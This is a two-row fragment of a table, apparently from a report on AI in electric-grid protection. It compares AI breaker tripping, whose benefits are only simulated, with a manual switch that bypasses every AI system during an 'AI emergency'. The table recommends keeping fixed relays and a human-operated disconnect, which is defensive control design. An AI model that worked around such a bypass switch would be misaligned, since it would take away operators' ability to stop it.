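| Tripping a breaker for a fault | Possible detection of faults that fixed relays miss (simulated) | The same (simulated) | The same (simulated) | Fixed relays, plus a capped number of AI trips on small feeders (argued) |
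| Disconnecting a plant or data centre in an AI emergency | Nothing known (argued) | Nothing known (argued) | Nothing known (argued) | Hand switch that bypasses every AI system (argued) |
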